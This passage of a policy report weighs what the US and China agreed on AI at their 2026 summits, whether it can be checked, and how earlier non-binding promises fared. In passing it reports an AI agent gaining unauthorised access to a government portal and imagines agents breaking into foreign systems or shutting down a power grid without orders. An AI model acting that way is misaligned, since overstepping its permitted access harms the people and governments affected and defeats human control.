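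Bargaining theorists would compare the channel with what governments would learn without it. Some of the news it is meant to carry comes out anyway. ChinaTechNews recounts that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and the incident became public without a hotline. At the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, according to Roytburg. The channel would add something to public reporting if it carried warnings early enough to act on, or news of incidents that a company or government would rather keep quiet.

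### What to look for next

The Board of Trade is a fair comparison because Trump and Xi agreed to it only four months earlier. The White House said the board had begun operating in the last week of September, but its first session came seven weeks later, and its agriculture group has since met for two days in Beijing, as UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reports. A government can evidently call a body operational before it has met, so an announcement that the AI channel is open should not be taken as proof that the two sides have used it.

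Four facts would be more persuasive, and outsiders could observe all of them:

1. Each government names the office that answers.
2. Both publish the same description, however short, of what calls for a notice.
3. Both confirm, separately, that one side sent a test message on a given day and the other replied.
4. After a real incident, the government that received the warning says that it came, and that it came before the press reports did.

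The first and third together would mean that the two governments had kept their promise to establish a channel. The second would make it possible to tell when one of them had failed to use it. The fourth goes beyond anything they have promised, and only it would show that the line is answered when it matters. A single clear failure would also be informative. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese government system and Beijing learns of it from a newspaper, the channel will belong on the list with the others, regardless of what the governments wrote in their fact sheets.

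Similar channels give a rough idea of how long to wait. The Moscow hotline took ten weeks to set up, the Board of Trade took six months to hold its first session, and the cybercrime hotline took nine months to get agreed procedures. Nine months from the Washington summit is late June 2027. Both governments say speed matters most on AI, but if neither has named an office by then, the AI channel will be the slowest of these to get started.

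## Did both sides agree, and to anything new?

The understanding Bessent described, that people should stay involved in military decisions, is much harder to trace than the incident channel because it has no published text and governments have been promising versions of it since 2022. To find out what Trump and Xi added in Shenzhen, a reader has to go through the earlier versions and check who accepted each one.

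### An old policy, published in 2022

In the summer of 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the conference that reviews the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October, the Pentagon repeated the promise in its nuclear policy review, pledging to keep a human "in the loop".

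The three governments called this consistent with long-standing policy, so by their own account it committed them to nothing new. Publishing it still made the policy more awkward to drop, and it let them ask China and Russia, which had not accepted the policy, to adopt it.

The word "informing" made the 2022 promise broad. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors. His job was to inform the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, not to make that decision himself. A promise limited to the final decision would allow a government to replace him with a program, but the 2022 promise would not, provided his judgement counted as critical.

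### The pledge that newspapers expected at Woodside

A few days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. The leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI.

The newspaper may have been right about the negotiations. Officials often put a sentence into a draft that the other side later strikes out, so an accurate description of Saturday's draft can still mislead readers about Wednesday's outcome. A leak before a summit is evidence of what one government hopes to announce, but little evidence of whether the other has accepted it.

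American officials were still asking for such a promise in May 2024, when Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, told reporters that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one the three allies had made. He would hardly have asked if he thought Beijing had already made the promise, so his request helps show what China had not yet agreed to by then.

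The nuclear part of the newspaper's prediction came true in Lima, a year after Woodside. The part about drones and other autonomous weapons did not, and no official seems to have claimed that the two leaders had agreed on anything like it until Bessent spoke to CNBC.

### Lima, in two accounts

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House reported that the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's foreign ministry reported the same affirmation in effectively the same words. According to both accounts, the leaders also stressed that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

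The sentence the two accounts share on this point is more persuasive evidence that both sides agreed because the accounts differ so much elsewhere. The Chinese account included Xi's four "red lines", among them Taiwan and China's political system, while the American account included Biden's complaints about Chinese support for Russia's arms industry.

Anyone can repeat this comparison with later summits:

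1. Find the sentence in each government's account, in its original language if possible.
2. Check who the subject is. "The two presidents affirmed" is evidence of consent, while "Xi stressed" records only what Xi said.
3. Search each government's earlier statements for the same phrase, to see whether it was new for that government.
4. Count as agreed only what both accounts attribute to both leaders.

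By these steps, Lima passes the test of agreement. Whether it was new depends on the country. The United States had already promised more in 2022, when it covered both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the work of informing that decision. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, which leaves out work like Petrov's. For China, it appears to have been the first public promise about AI and nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a narrower promise, at least in what it asked of others, in return for China's consent.

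The Lima agreement probably did not change Chinese plans at the time. The Communist Party keeps tight control of nuclear weapons and would not want a general or a machine to use them without permission. But the Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles after a warning of attack and before the enemy's missiles land, which would leave its leaders only minutes to respond. They would be most tempted to use software for the tasks that fill those minutes, such as confirming the warning and preparing the options. Most of these tasks come before the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi reserved for people.

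The following month, in December 2024, Congress passed a defence law making it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. So by the time Trump returned to office, a promise to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons was no longer new for either country.

### A vote at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of building AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by more than 100 votes to fewer than ten. None of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

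The American vote against the UN text doesn't show that Washington had gone back on Lima. A government can reject a UN text because of any paragraph in it, or because it objects to the UN taking up the subject. The Trump administration objected to UN involvement in AI in general. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. The administration would probably have voted the same way whether it intended to keep people in charge of its missiles or to automate them.

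The vote still has some value as evidence, because it shows that the nuclear powers were willing to state the principle but not to support a broader text that non-nuclear states could cite against them. If the United States and China had both backed such a text, there would have been good reason to think their position had changed.

### Three versions in one interview

Bessent is a well-placed witness to what happened in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He is the lead American official on maintaining relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and he was at Trump's side when the talks opened, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. But in a single CNBC interview the next day he described the understanding in three ways, which The Straits Times quoted:

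- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

A viewer could take these as the same idea, but they would permit different things. The table applies them to four invented cases.

| Case | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launch of a major operation |
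|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile with nobody pressing a button | Not allowed | Allowed, unless self-defence counts as major | Allowed, for the same reason |
| A commander sends out 100 drones, which then choose their own targets | Not allowed | Unclear | Allowed, because a person launched the operation |
| A program selects 500 targets and an officer approves the list in one minute | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
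| An AI agent shuts down a rival's power grid without orders | Not allowed, if a military runs the agent | Not allowed, if a cyberattack counts as a military action | Not allowed, on the same condition |

The broadest version would be a new and demanding commitment for the United States. A January 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and for decades American warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. A ban covering literally "any military decisions" would require switching off that automatic mode. American admirals are unlikely to have agreed to this, so Bessent probably didn't mean the phrase literally, or hadn't checked with them. The version about launching operations would require very little, since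 every large American operation already begins with an order from a person.

Other American plans do not suggest that the administration was preparing for the broad version. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, noted that Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in warfare, but Congress had passed neither. The command could still keep people involved in large operations, but if Shenzhen had changed American policy, the command's plans would be an obvious place to see it.

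Reporters then changed the wording slightly. The Bloomberg article in Mint opened with an agreement that AI should "never" take major military actions autonomously, which is firmer than Bessent's "should not". The Reuters article in The Straits Times described an agreement requiring human involvement "and other safeguards", but didn't quote Bessent mentioning any others. Neither change was unreasonable in a news story, but someone who read only these articles could easily think the two governments had negotiated a list of safeguards.

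### What Xi said, and what "the two sides" agreed

The Chinese side published its account on the afternoon of the meeting. Xinhua's Chinese-language readout gives Xi's remarks, then Trump's, then what the two sides agreed. Both leaders mention AI in their remarks, but the readout does not include it among the things that "the two sides" agreed.

Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the English wording that Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua. In the same readout, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, a point that Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) repeated in English. The readout does not mention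 military AI.

Xinhua seems to have taken care to keep the two leaders' terms separate. It used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi. According to KJZZ, Trump told reporters the next day that Xi liked his term too. When a reporter asked about the American usage in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied politely that it attached importance to the matter.

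Even a careful reader can mistake separate statements for an agreement by not checking the subject of each sentence. The Straits Times, in its article on the chip dispute, reported that according to the Chinese readout both sides had "pledged greater cooperation on artificial intelligence". In the Chinese text, Xi called for coordination and Trump called for cooperation, in separate paragraphs. The two leaders may well agree, but Xinhua did not report that they had agreed on cooperation, whereas the Chinese foreign ministry did report agreement on nuclear weapons after Lima.

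Xi's phrase was not new either. He had urged the same thing at the White House eight weeks earlier while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported that Xi had also told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The wording goes back at least to October 2023, when China included the same Chinese clause about keeping AI under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a general statement of principles. Xi was repeating a standard Chinese position, and would probably have done so whatever Trump said.

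### The missing American text

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) within hours of the September summit. After Shenzhen, it instead published *ICYMI* (2026), which promoted an interview that Trump had given to Fox News from Shenzhen "last night". That was the evening of 18 November in Washington and the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump met Xi that afternoon, so he must have given the interview before the meeting and could not have described its results.

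CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted just after the summit that the White House had yet to release a readout. The following week VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. The White House's Rapid Response account posted the clip and text of Bessent's sentence on X, but the White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for more detail, according to Frudd. The United States does not appear to have released a fact sheet on the meeting by early December, and Beijing does not appear to have confirmed or denied what Bessent said.

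Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that the joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day had only four numbered points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) checked whether the declaration contained anything new and traced its nuclear vow to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, 41 years earlier. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the promised dialogue on nuclear risks had no time frame and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

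The declaration does not mention AI, although one more clause in its nuclear paragraph could have repeated the Lima understanding. This omission counts only slightly against Bessent, because Russia was not part of that understanding and would have had to accept the clause, and because diplomats had probably settled the text before Trump and Xi met.

### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

After Shenzhen, some headlines reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that comes from neither government's written account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes it to Trump's 19 November interview with NBC, in which he said it was good to have at least minimum guardrails.

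The exact wording is doubtful because the quotation was probably translated into another language and back. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its article converts dollars into yen and calls the US–China Board of Trade a "Trade Council". The Korea Times reported more plainly that Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good. Neither report identifies a guardrail, and BigGo Finance quotes Trump as saying of the word "minimum" that the leaders "didn't get into the definition".

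Trump's interest in guardrails was a change. On the morning of the September summit, he expected no moves towards them, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg. KJZZ called his November announcement a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. But on the day he met Xi, he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as CNA reported, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules. He may have meant that he would accept rules he and Xi wrote but not anyone else's, which would be a real change in attitude but not yet a rule.

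### Lima and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation" |
| Verbs | Both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain" | Bessent: both leaders "agreed" that humans "should" be involved. Xi: the two countries "should" ensure human control |
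| Written text | No joint statement, but a sentence in each government's account | None on military AI |
| Confirmation by both sides | Yes, in matching words | No. Beijing has published only Xi's general principle |
| Defined terms | None, though most people would recognise a decision to use nuclear weapons | None. "Major", "involved" and "operation" are all open |
| Means of checking | None | None |

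Lima was not a very demanding agreement. Neither government said how it would keep the promise, and human control is about as hard to inspect for nuclear weapons as for other weapons. Its advantage over Shenzhen is that American and Chinese officials who disagree about what their leaders promised can both look it up.

### Did Shenzhen widen Lima?

There is a reasonable case that China did agree. Bessent was there when the talks opened, and he said "agreed", a word he had used with care in his New York speech ten days earlier. His counterpart He Lifeng was also at the meeting, so if Bessent had invented the understanding, Beijing would have known at once and could have said so. The content also fits China's December 2021 position paper, which called for weapon systems to always remain under human control. Xi could have accepted Bessent's sentence without giving up anything he had publicly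 claimed for his own forces.

On this view, the text is missing because the leaders agreed on a principle in conversation and left their officials to write it into the action plan later. Chinese negotiators often work in that order. If they do so again here, Shenzhen will have covered the part of the Woodside story that Lima left out.

The other possibility is that Trump said people should stay in charge of military AI, Xi said AI should always remain under human control, both nodded, and Bessent called it an agreement. That would not have been dishonest, because people often leave a friendly meeting believing they agreed on more than anyone said.

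Several details fit this account better. Bessent's three versions differ in scope, which is unlikely if he had an agreed sentence to repeat. Trump described the guardrails as something he and Xi were "going to do". The four senior Chinese participants named by Xinhua did not include the defence minister, who would have had to carry out any limit on operations. And the Chinese account attributes the statement closest to Bessent's to Xi alone, though it attributes the action plan to "the two sides" two paragraphs later.

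The two governments might not mean the same thing by human control. In UN talks in 2018, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they had all of several features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. By that standard, it may be enough that a person can switch the weapon off. The Pentagon's directive is about human judgement over the use of force, which has more to do with what commanders understand beforehand. So Trump and Xi could have sincerely agreed in Shenzhen while having different rules in mind.

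The evidence so far suggests that Bessent was describing a shared sentiment. Both governments have confirmed only that each leader wants people to remain in control of AI, which Xi had been saying for three years. Bessent's addition about how far that principle extends is an American claim and should be recorded as his, not Xi's.

Even a sentiment may have been worth something on the American side. Biden made the Lima promise, and Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Using a nuclear weapon is clearly a major military action, so if Trump holds the view that Bessent attributed to him, he also accepts what Biden affirmed in Lima. That would be a modest result, but it would mean the nuclear promise had outlasted a change to a rival administration.

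### What text would settle it

The action plan is the most likely place to find an answer, because both governments will presumably publish or describe it. An invented example shows what to look for: "The two sides agreed that no major military operation will begin without the approval of a responsible commander." If the Chinese and American versions both contained this commitment, Bessent would have been right, and Shenzhen would have extended the Lima commitment beyond nuclear weapons. To show this, the sentence would need to have both countries as its subject and include a word such as "military". A repeat of the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons would suggest that Beijing had declined to go further, and another call for AI to remain under human control would be no advance on the position in October 2023.

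Agreement would still leave the meaning of "major" open. The negotiators could improve on Shenzhen without a complete definition by listing a few cases that always count as major, such as any strike on the other country's territory, any attack on its satellites and any use of nuclear weapons. They could also say whether a person must approve the targets or only the start of the operation, which would settle the case of the 100 drones.

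Neither government has to wait for the plan to confirm the understanding. China's defence ministry takes reporters' questions every month and could confirm Bessent's account in a sentence. CNA expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give each side another chance to put the understanding in writing. If the Chinese account of that meeting again attributes the call for human control to Xi alone, and the White House again publishes nothing, it will be difficult to keep treating Shenzhen as an agreement that officials haven't had time to write down.

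## Do promises change conduct without legal force or inspection?

The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen has no legal force, and neither government could inspect the other's forces to check it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi also promised, without a treaty or inspections, not to hack companies for commercial gain. Security companies were already counting break-ins, so outsiders can compare that promise with what hackers did. Two older cases help separate the effect of legal force from other possible influences. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which was legally binding. In 1991 Washington and Moscow announced nuclear cuts that no treaty required, and they made most of them.

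### Two presidents make the same promise

Hackers in China had been stealing designs and business plans from American companies for years. On 16 September 2015 Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later he and Xi appeared together at the White House, and each said his government would not steal trade secrets.

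The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) contains the written version of the promise. The US and Chinese governments agreed that they would neither steal intellectual property by hacking nor "knowingly support" others who did. Intellectual property here included trade secrets and other private business information. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

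This wording specifies who must refrain and from what, but it does not prohibit most spying. A government could still break into a rival's defence ministry, and perhaps into a company that makes parts for fighter aircraft, because it could claim a military purpose. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, thought the promise might not cover defence contractors or technologies with both civilian and military uses.

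Both leaders agreed to the promise in front of reporters. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama announced it and Xi repeated it a few minutes later. Xi's version, in the interpreter's English, did not mention commercial advantage, so taken literally it was broader than the promise in the fact sheet. Segal and Laskai noted that China later made similar promises to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

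On paper, neither government promised anything new. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, and Xi said that China opposed and combated the theft of commercial secrets. The promise required China to change its conduct only if Xi's claim was false. American prosecutors evidently thought it was, since they had charged five Chinese army officers with this kind of theft the year before.

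The follow-up arrangements were far more detailed than anything in the AI texts of September 2026. The fact sheet listed four Chinese ministries and agencies that would join a new dialogue on cybercrime, and named the US Attorney General and Secretary of Homeland Security as co-chairs. The first meeting was due by the end of 2015, and two a year were to follow. The officials would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help. They met on schedule in December 2015 and twice in 2016. The Trump administration then replaced the dialogue with a new format, which met once, in October 2017.

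Neither side accepted inspections or agreed on a penalty. Obama said he would watch to see whether words were "followed by actions", and he kept the option of sanctions.

### What FireEye counted

Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of whether the hacking had stopped. FireEye's analysts searched the company's records back to early 2013 for successful break-ins by 72 groups that they suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. They found 262, of which 182 were on American organisations' networks.

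Break-ins had fallen steeply. Segal and Laskai give FireEye's count as 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016, while Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) gives the fall as 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise, so comparing only 2013 with 2016 would overstate the promise's effect. The count dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

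The hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. The study lists ten examples, including a healthcare organisation, an aerospace company and four firms connected with semiconductors. FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network after the promise in any of these ten cases. Intruders had stolen passwords and installed hidden ways back in, and in two cases they appeared to be preparing files to take.

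It's hard to say whether any of this broke the promise. Some of the files concerned navigation technology, which would interest both a navy and a manufacturer, and FireEye could not see what anyone did with them. It also doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. Some hackers in China are soldiers, while others are contractors, nationalists or ordinary criminals. Xi had told Obama that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people.

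FireEye counted only what it found through its investigations and its customers' systems, so it saw more where it had more clients. Hackers who learned to hide better would have disappeared from the count even if they had kept breaking in. Still, FireEye could observe a good deal without inspecting sites in China, because the break-ins happened on the victims' computers.

### Why did the hacking fall?

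FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government. The dates help to sort these explanations.

| Event | Date | Could it have started the decline in mid-2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi steps up a campaign against corruption, which later reaches officials using state resources for themselves | January 2013 | Yes, if it took a year to reach the hackers |
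| A security report traces years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit | February 2013 | Possibly, after a delay |
| The United States indicts five Chinese army officers | May 2014 | Yes |
| News reports describe American plans for sanctions | August and September 2015 | No |
| Obama and Xi make their promise | September 2015 | No |
| China reorganises its army and gives cyber operations a higher status | December 2015 | Only if the preparations began much earlier |

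The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it best explains the promise. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. The indictment fits the start of the decline almost to the month, but that could be a coincidence, and the five officers were never likely to stand trial.

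A Lawfare commentary interpreted the same evidence as cooperation more than coercion. On this account, Xi already wanted control over military units that were using state computers for their own purposes, and the United States helped him because American reports showed him and everyone else what those units were doing.

Segal and Laskai raised the harsher possibility that Beijing was moving commercial spying from the army, whose hackers were easy to notice, to more skilled people in the Ministry of State Security. In that case, the promise required almost nothing that Beijing wasn't already planning to do. They also considered whether China kept its word while relations with Washington were good and stopped when they soured. Attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, rose in 2015 as attacks on American networks fell, which suggests that Beijing was adjusting to American pressure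 and had not given up commercial spying.

Later events give some support to both explanations. Security companies reported more Chinese attacks from 2017, Trump's first year in office and a year before his first large tariffs on China. So the tariffs can't have caused the revival, though worsening relations might have. The promise probably helped keep the number of break-ins low for a year or two after other pressures had brought it down. FireEye's figures can't show more than that, because nobody knows how far the decline would have gone without the promise.

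### American officials call the promise broken

In March 2018 Trump signed a memorandum that accused China of conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks (Federal Register, 2018). The Office of the US Trade Representative claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement. The State Department was more cautious, and in July would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

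By November the accusations were blunter. Jeff Sessions, then Attorney General, said that the commitment obviously "has not been kept", as quoted in the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018). A week later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters. Since Joyce was accusing China, he had little reason to concede the drop unless he believed it.

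The trade office had an interest in finding a breach, because it was defending tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. Its evidence was also uneven. One item was a survey in which 68% of security staff blamed China for the attacks they saw. Another was an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers for stealing jet-engine designs while a Chinese state company was trying to build such an engine. The promise forbids this kind of theft, but the Justice Department dated the break-ins from January 2010 to May 2015, before Obama and Xi made the promise.

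An earlier indictment charged three people at Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with thefts that included satellite-navigation data taken in January 2016. The date and commercial motive are consistent with a breach of the promise, but prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered the theft, and the promise covers only theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports.

The pattern of reports makes a breach likely, and American agencies may have had better evidence that they kept secret. Still, the verdict depended heavily on its timing. A compliance coder would probably have given China a good mark at the usual one-year deadline in 2016, but would have been inclined to fail it in 2018.

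### The Soviet Union breaks a binding ban

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention is legally binding, but it does not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

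The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

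The United States kept its promise under the same treaty, also without inspection. But Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. So the convention doesn't seem to have changed either superpower's plans much.

Visits might have helped both to expose cheating and to reassure rivals. A British and American team went to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviets were developing weapons, although Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for. That December a senior Biopreparat official, Ken Alibek, toured American sites. He had long assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and later wrote that the tour persuaded him they weren't. Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats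 and endanger companies' secrets. Arms-control analysts now see much the same difficulty with AI.

### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow left American officials worried about thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons, many of them in republics that were about to become independent. START had taken nine years, so a new treaty would have been too slow. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush instead announced steps the United States would take on its own and invited Moscow to match them.

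Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of short-range land-based missiles, and to take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were political commitments that each leader made separately, with no inspections.

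The Americans had withdrawn the weapons by July 1992 and finished dismantling the last of the artillery shells in 2003. They kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe, which Bush had not promised to remove. Moscow brought its short-range weapons back to Russia from the other republics by May 1992, and later reported that it had taken such weapons off its ships.

Russia's record on *destroying* warheads is less clear. In 2000, the year Yeltsin had promised the work would be done, Russia's foreign minister said the country was about to finish destroying missile warheads, artillery shells and nuclear mines. Four years later an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry replied that Russia had no obligation to keep them. Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter because there was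 no agreement to let anyone count the warheads.

Both governments had strong reasons to act anyway. The American army had little use for shells that would have exploded in a newly united Germany, and Soviet leaders were as afraid as the Americans that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. But Gorbachev is unlikely to have made the same offer that week if Bush had stayed silent. He could also see part of the American withdrawal happening. This suggests that a promise can affect a rival's conduct even if the government making it would have acted without it.

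### Do treaties constrain governments or attract the willing?

A few famous cases can't show whether governments acted because they had promised to or because they already wanted to. Political scientists have looked for a promise that many countries could make or decline, and found one in the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as a company's bill for imports. Acceptance is voluntary, but a country can't later withdraw it. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach, but it publishes each country's policies, so lenders and traders can see who restricts payments.

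Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that a legal promise to keep payments open is enough to change what governments do, because investors expect governments to keep it and a government that disappoints them damages its reputation. Governments complied more when others in their region did, as one would expect if they were competing for the same investors. After she allowed for other measured differences between countries, those that had made the promise were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments.

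von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. The raw gap is large. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%, against 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%, for those that had not. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups afterwards won't show whether it works.

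The IMF made this problem worse by urging governments to lift their restrictions before signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing, so they were already behaving like countries that had signed. Von Stein estimated the decision to sign and the later conduct together, to allow for unmeasurable factors, such as political will, that could affect both. On her estimate, the legal promise did little by itself.

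Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract willing governments and then make it harder for them to change their minds. They also objected that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about unobserved factors, and that selection explained little of the difference between her results and the earlier ones. When they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories, they still found an effect.

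The fall in restrictions before signing is consistent with both sides' arguments. A government that wanted the IMF's approval had to lift its restrictions first, so the prospect of making the promise may have changed its conduct years in advance. Hackers may have paused before Xi's visit in 2015 for a similar reason. A study that measures conduct only from the day of signing would miss any earlier change.

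For a rival, the dispute matters most when circumstances change. If only willing governments sign, a signature is still useful evidence of what they want now. But a willing government can later become unwilling, and then only a real constraint will hold it to its promise.

A much broader review, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects" (2022), suggests that enforcement matters. Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to trade, and found consistent benefits only in trade and finance. Elsewhere, means of enforcement were the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed likely to improve results. The same doubt applies here, though, since governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply. Because finance is one of the two areas where treaties work best, the IMF's Article VIII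 probably gives too favourable an idea of what a treaty could do for military AI.

### What went with changed conduct

The table separates the two sides of each superpower agreement, because they sometimes behaved differently under the same words.

| Promise | Legally binding? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Did the government want to do it anyway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, commercial hacking | No | Often, on victims' networks | Partly | Fewer break-ins at first, then probable breaches |
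| United States, biological weapons | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Kept |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Yes | Hardly | No | Broken in secret |
| United States, nuclear cuts of 1991 | No | In part | Yes | Kept |
| Soviet Union and Russia, nuclear cuts of 1991 | No | In part | Mostly | Largely kept, by Russia's account |
| IMF members, open payments | Yes | Yes, in published data | Usually | No restrictions in 74% of yearly observations |

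Of everything in the table, whether the government itself wanted to do what it promised best explains which promises were kept, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Legal force does not explain the difference. The hacking promise is the most interesting case because China had something to gain by breaking it. The United States could see many of the break-ins and had threatened sanctions, and China held back for a time. A promise without inspectors did some good when the victims could detect a breach and had a way to respond.

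Legal force and inspection may still matter. Six cases are too few to separate so many possible causes, and nobody can test how the 1972 treaty would have worked with inspectors. The judgement of what each government wanted also relies partly on how that government later behaved, so it was bound to fit the results. The table also leaves out any violation that has stayed secret, and the Soviet violation might still be listed as "suspected" if Pasechnik had not defected.

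Promises about AI could be harder to keep than the promises in these cases, because an officer could remove a software limit in an afternoon, while a government that has dismantled an artillery shell needs time and money to replace it. As with the biological ban, neither side could easily see the other break the Shenzhen understanding, and that similarity should worry a rival most. A promise to report escaped AI agents is closer to the hacking case, at least for agents that reach another country's networks.

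FireEye could show that the decline came before the promise only because it had records from 2013. Someone could prepare the same test for the incident channel by starting a monthly count of cross-border break-ins by AI agents now and recording how the victims discovered each one.

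## What have rivals accepted in multilateral declarations?

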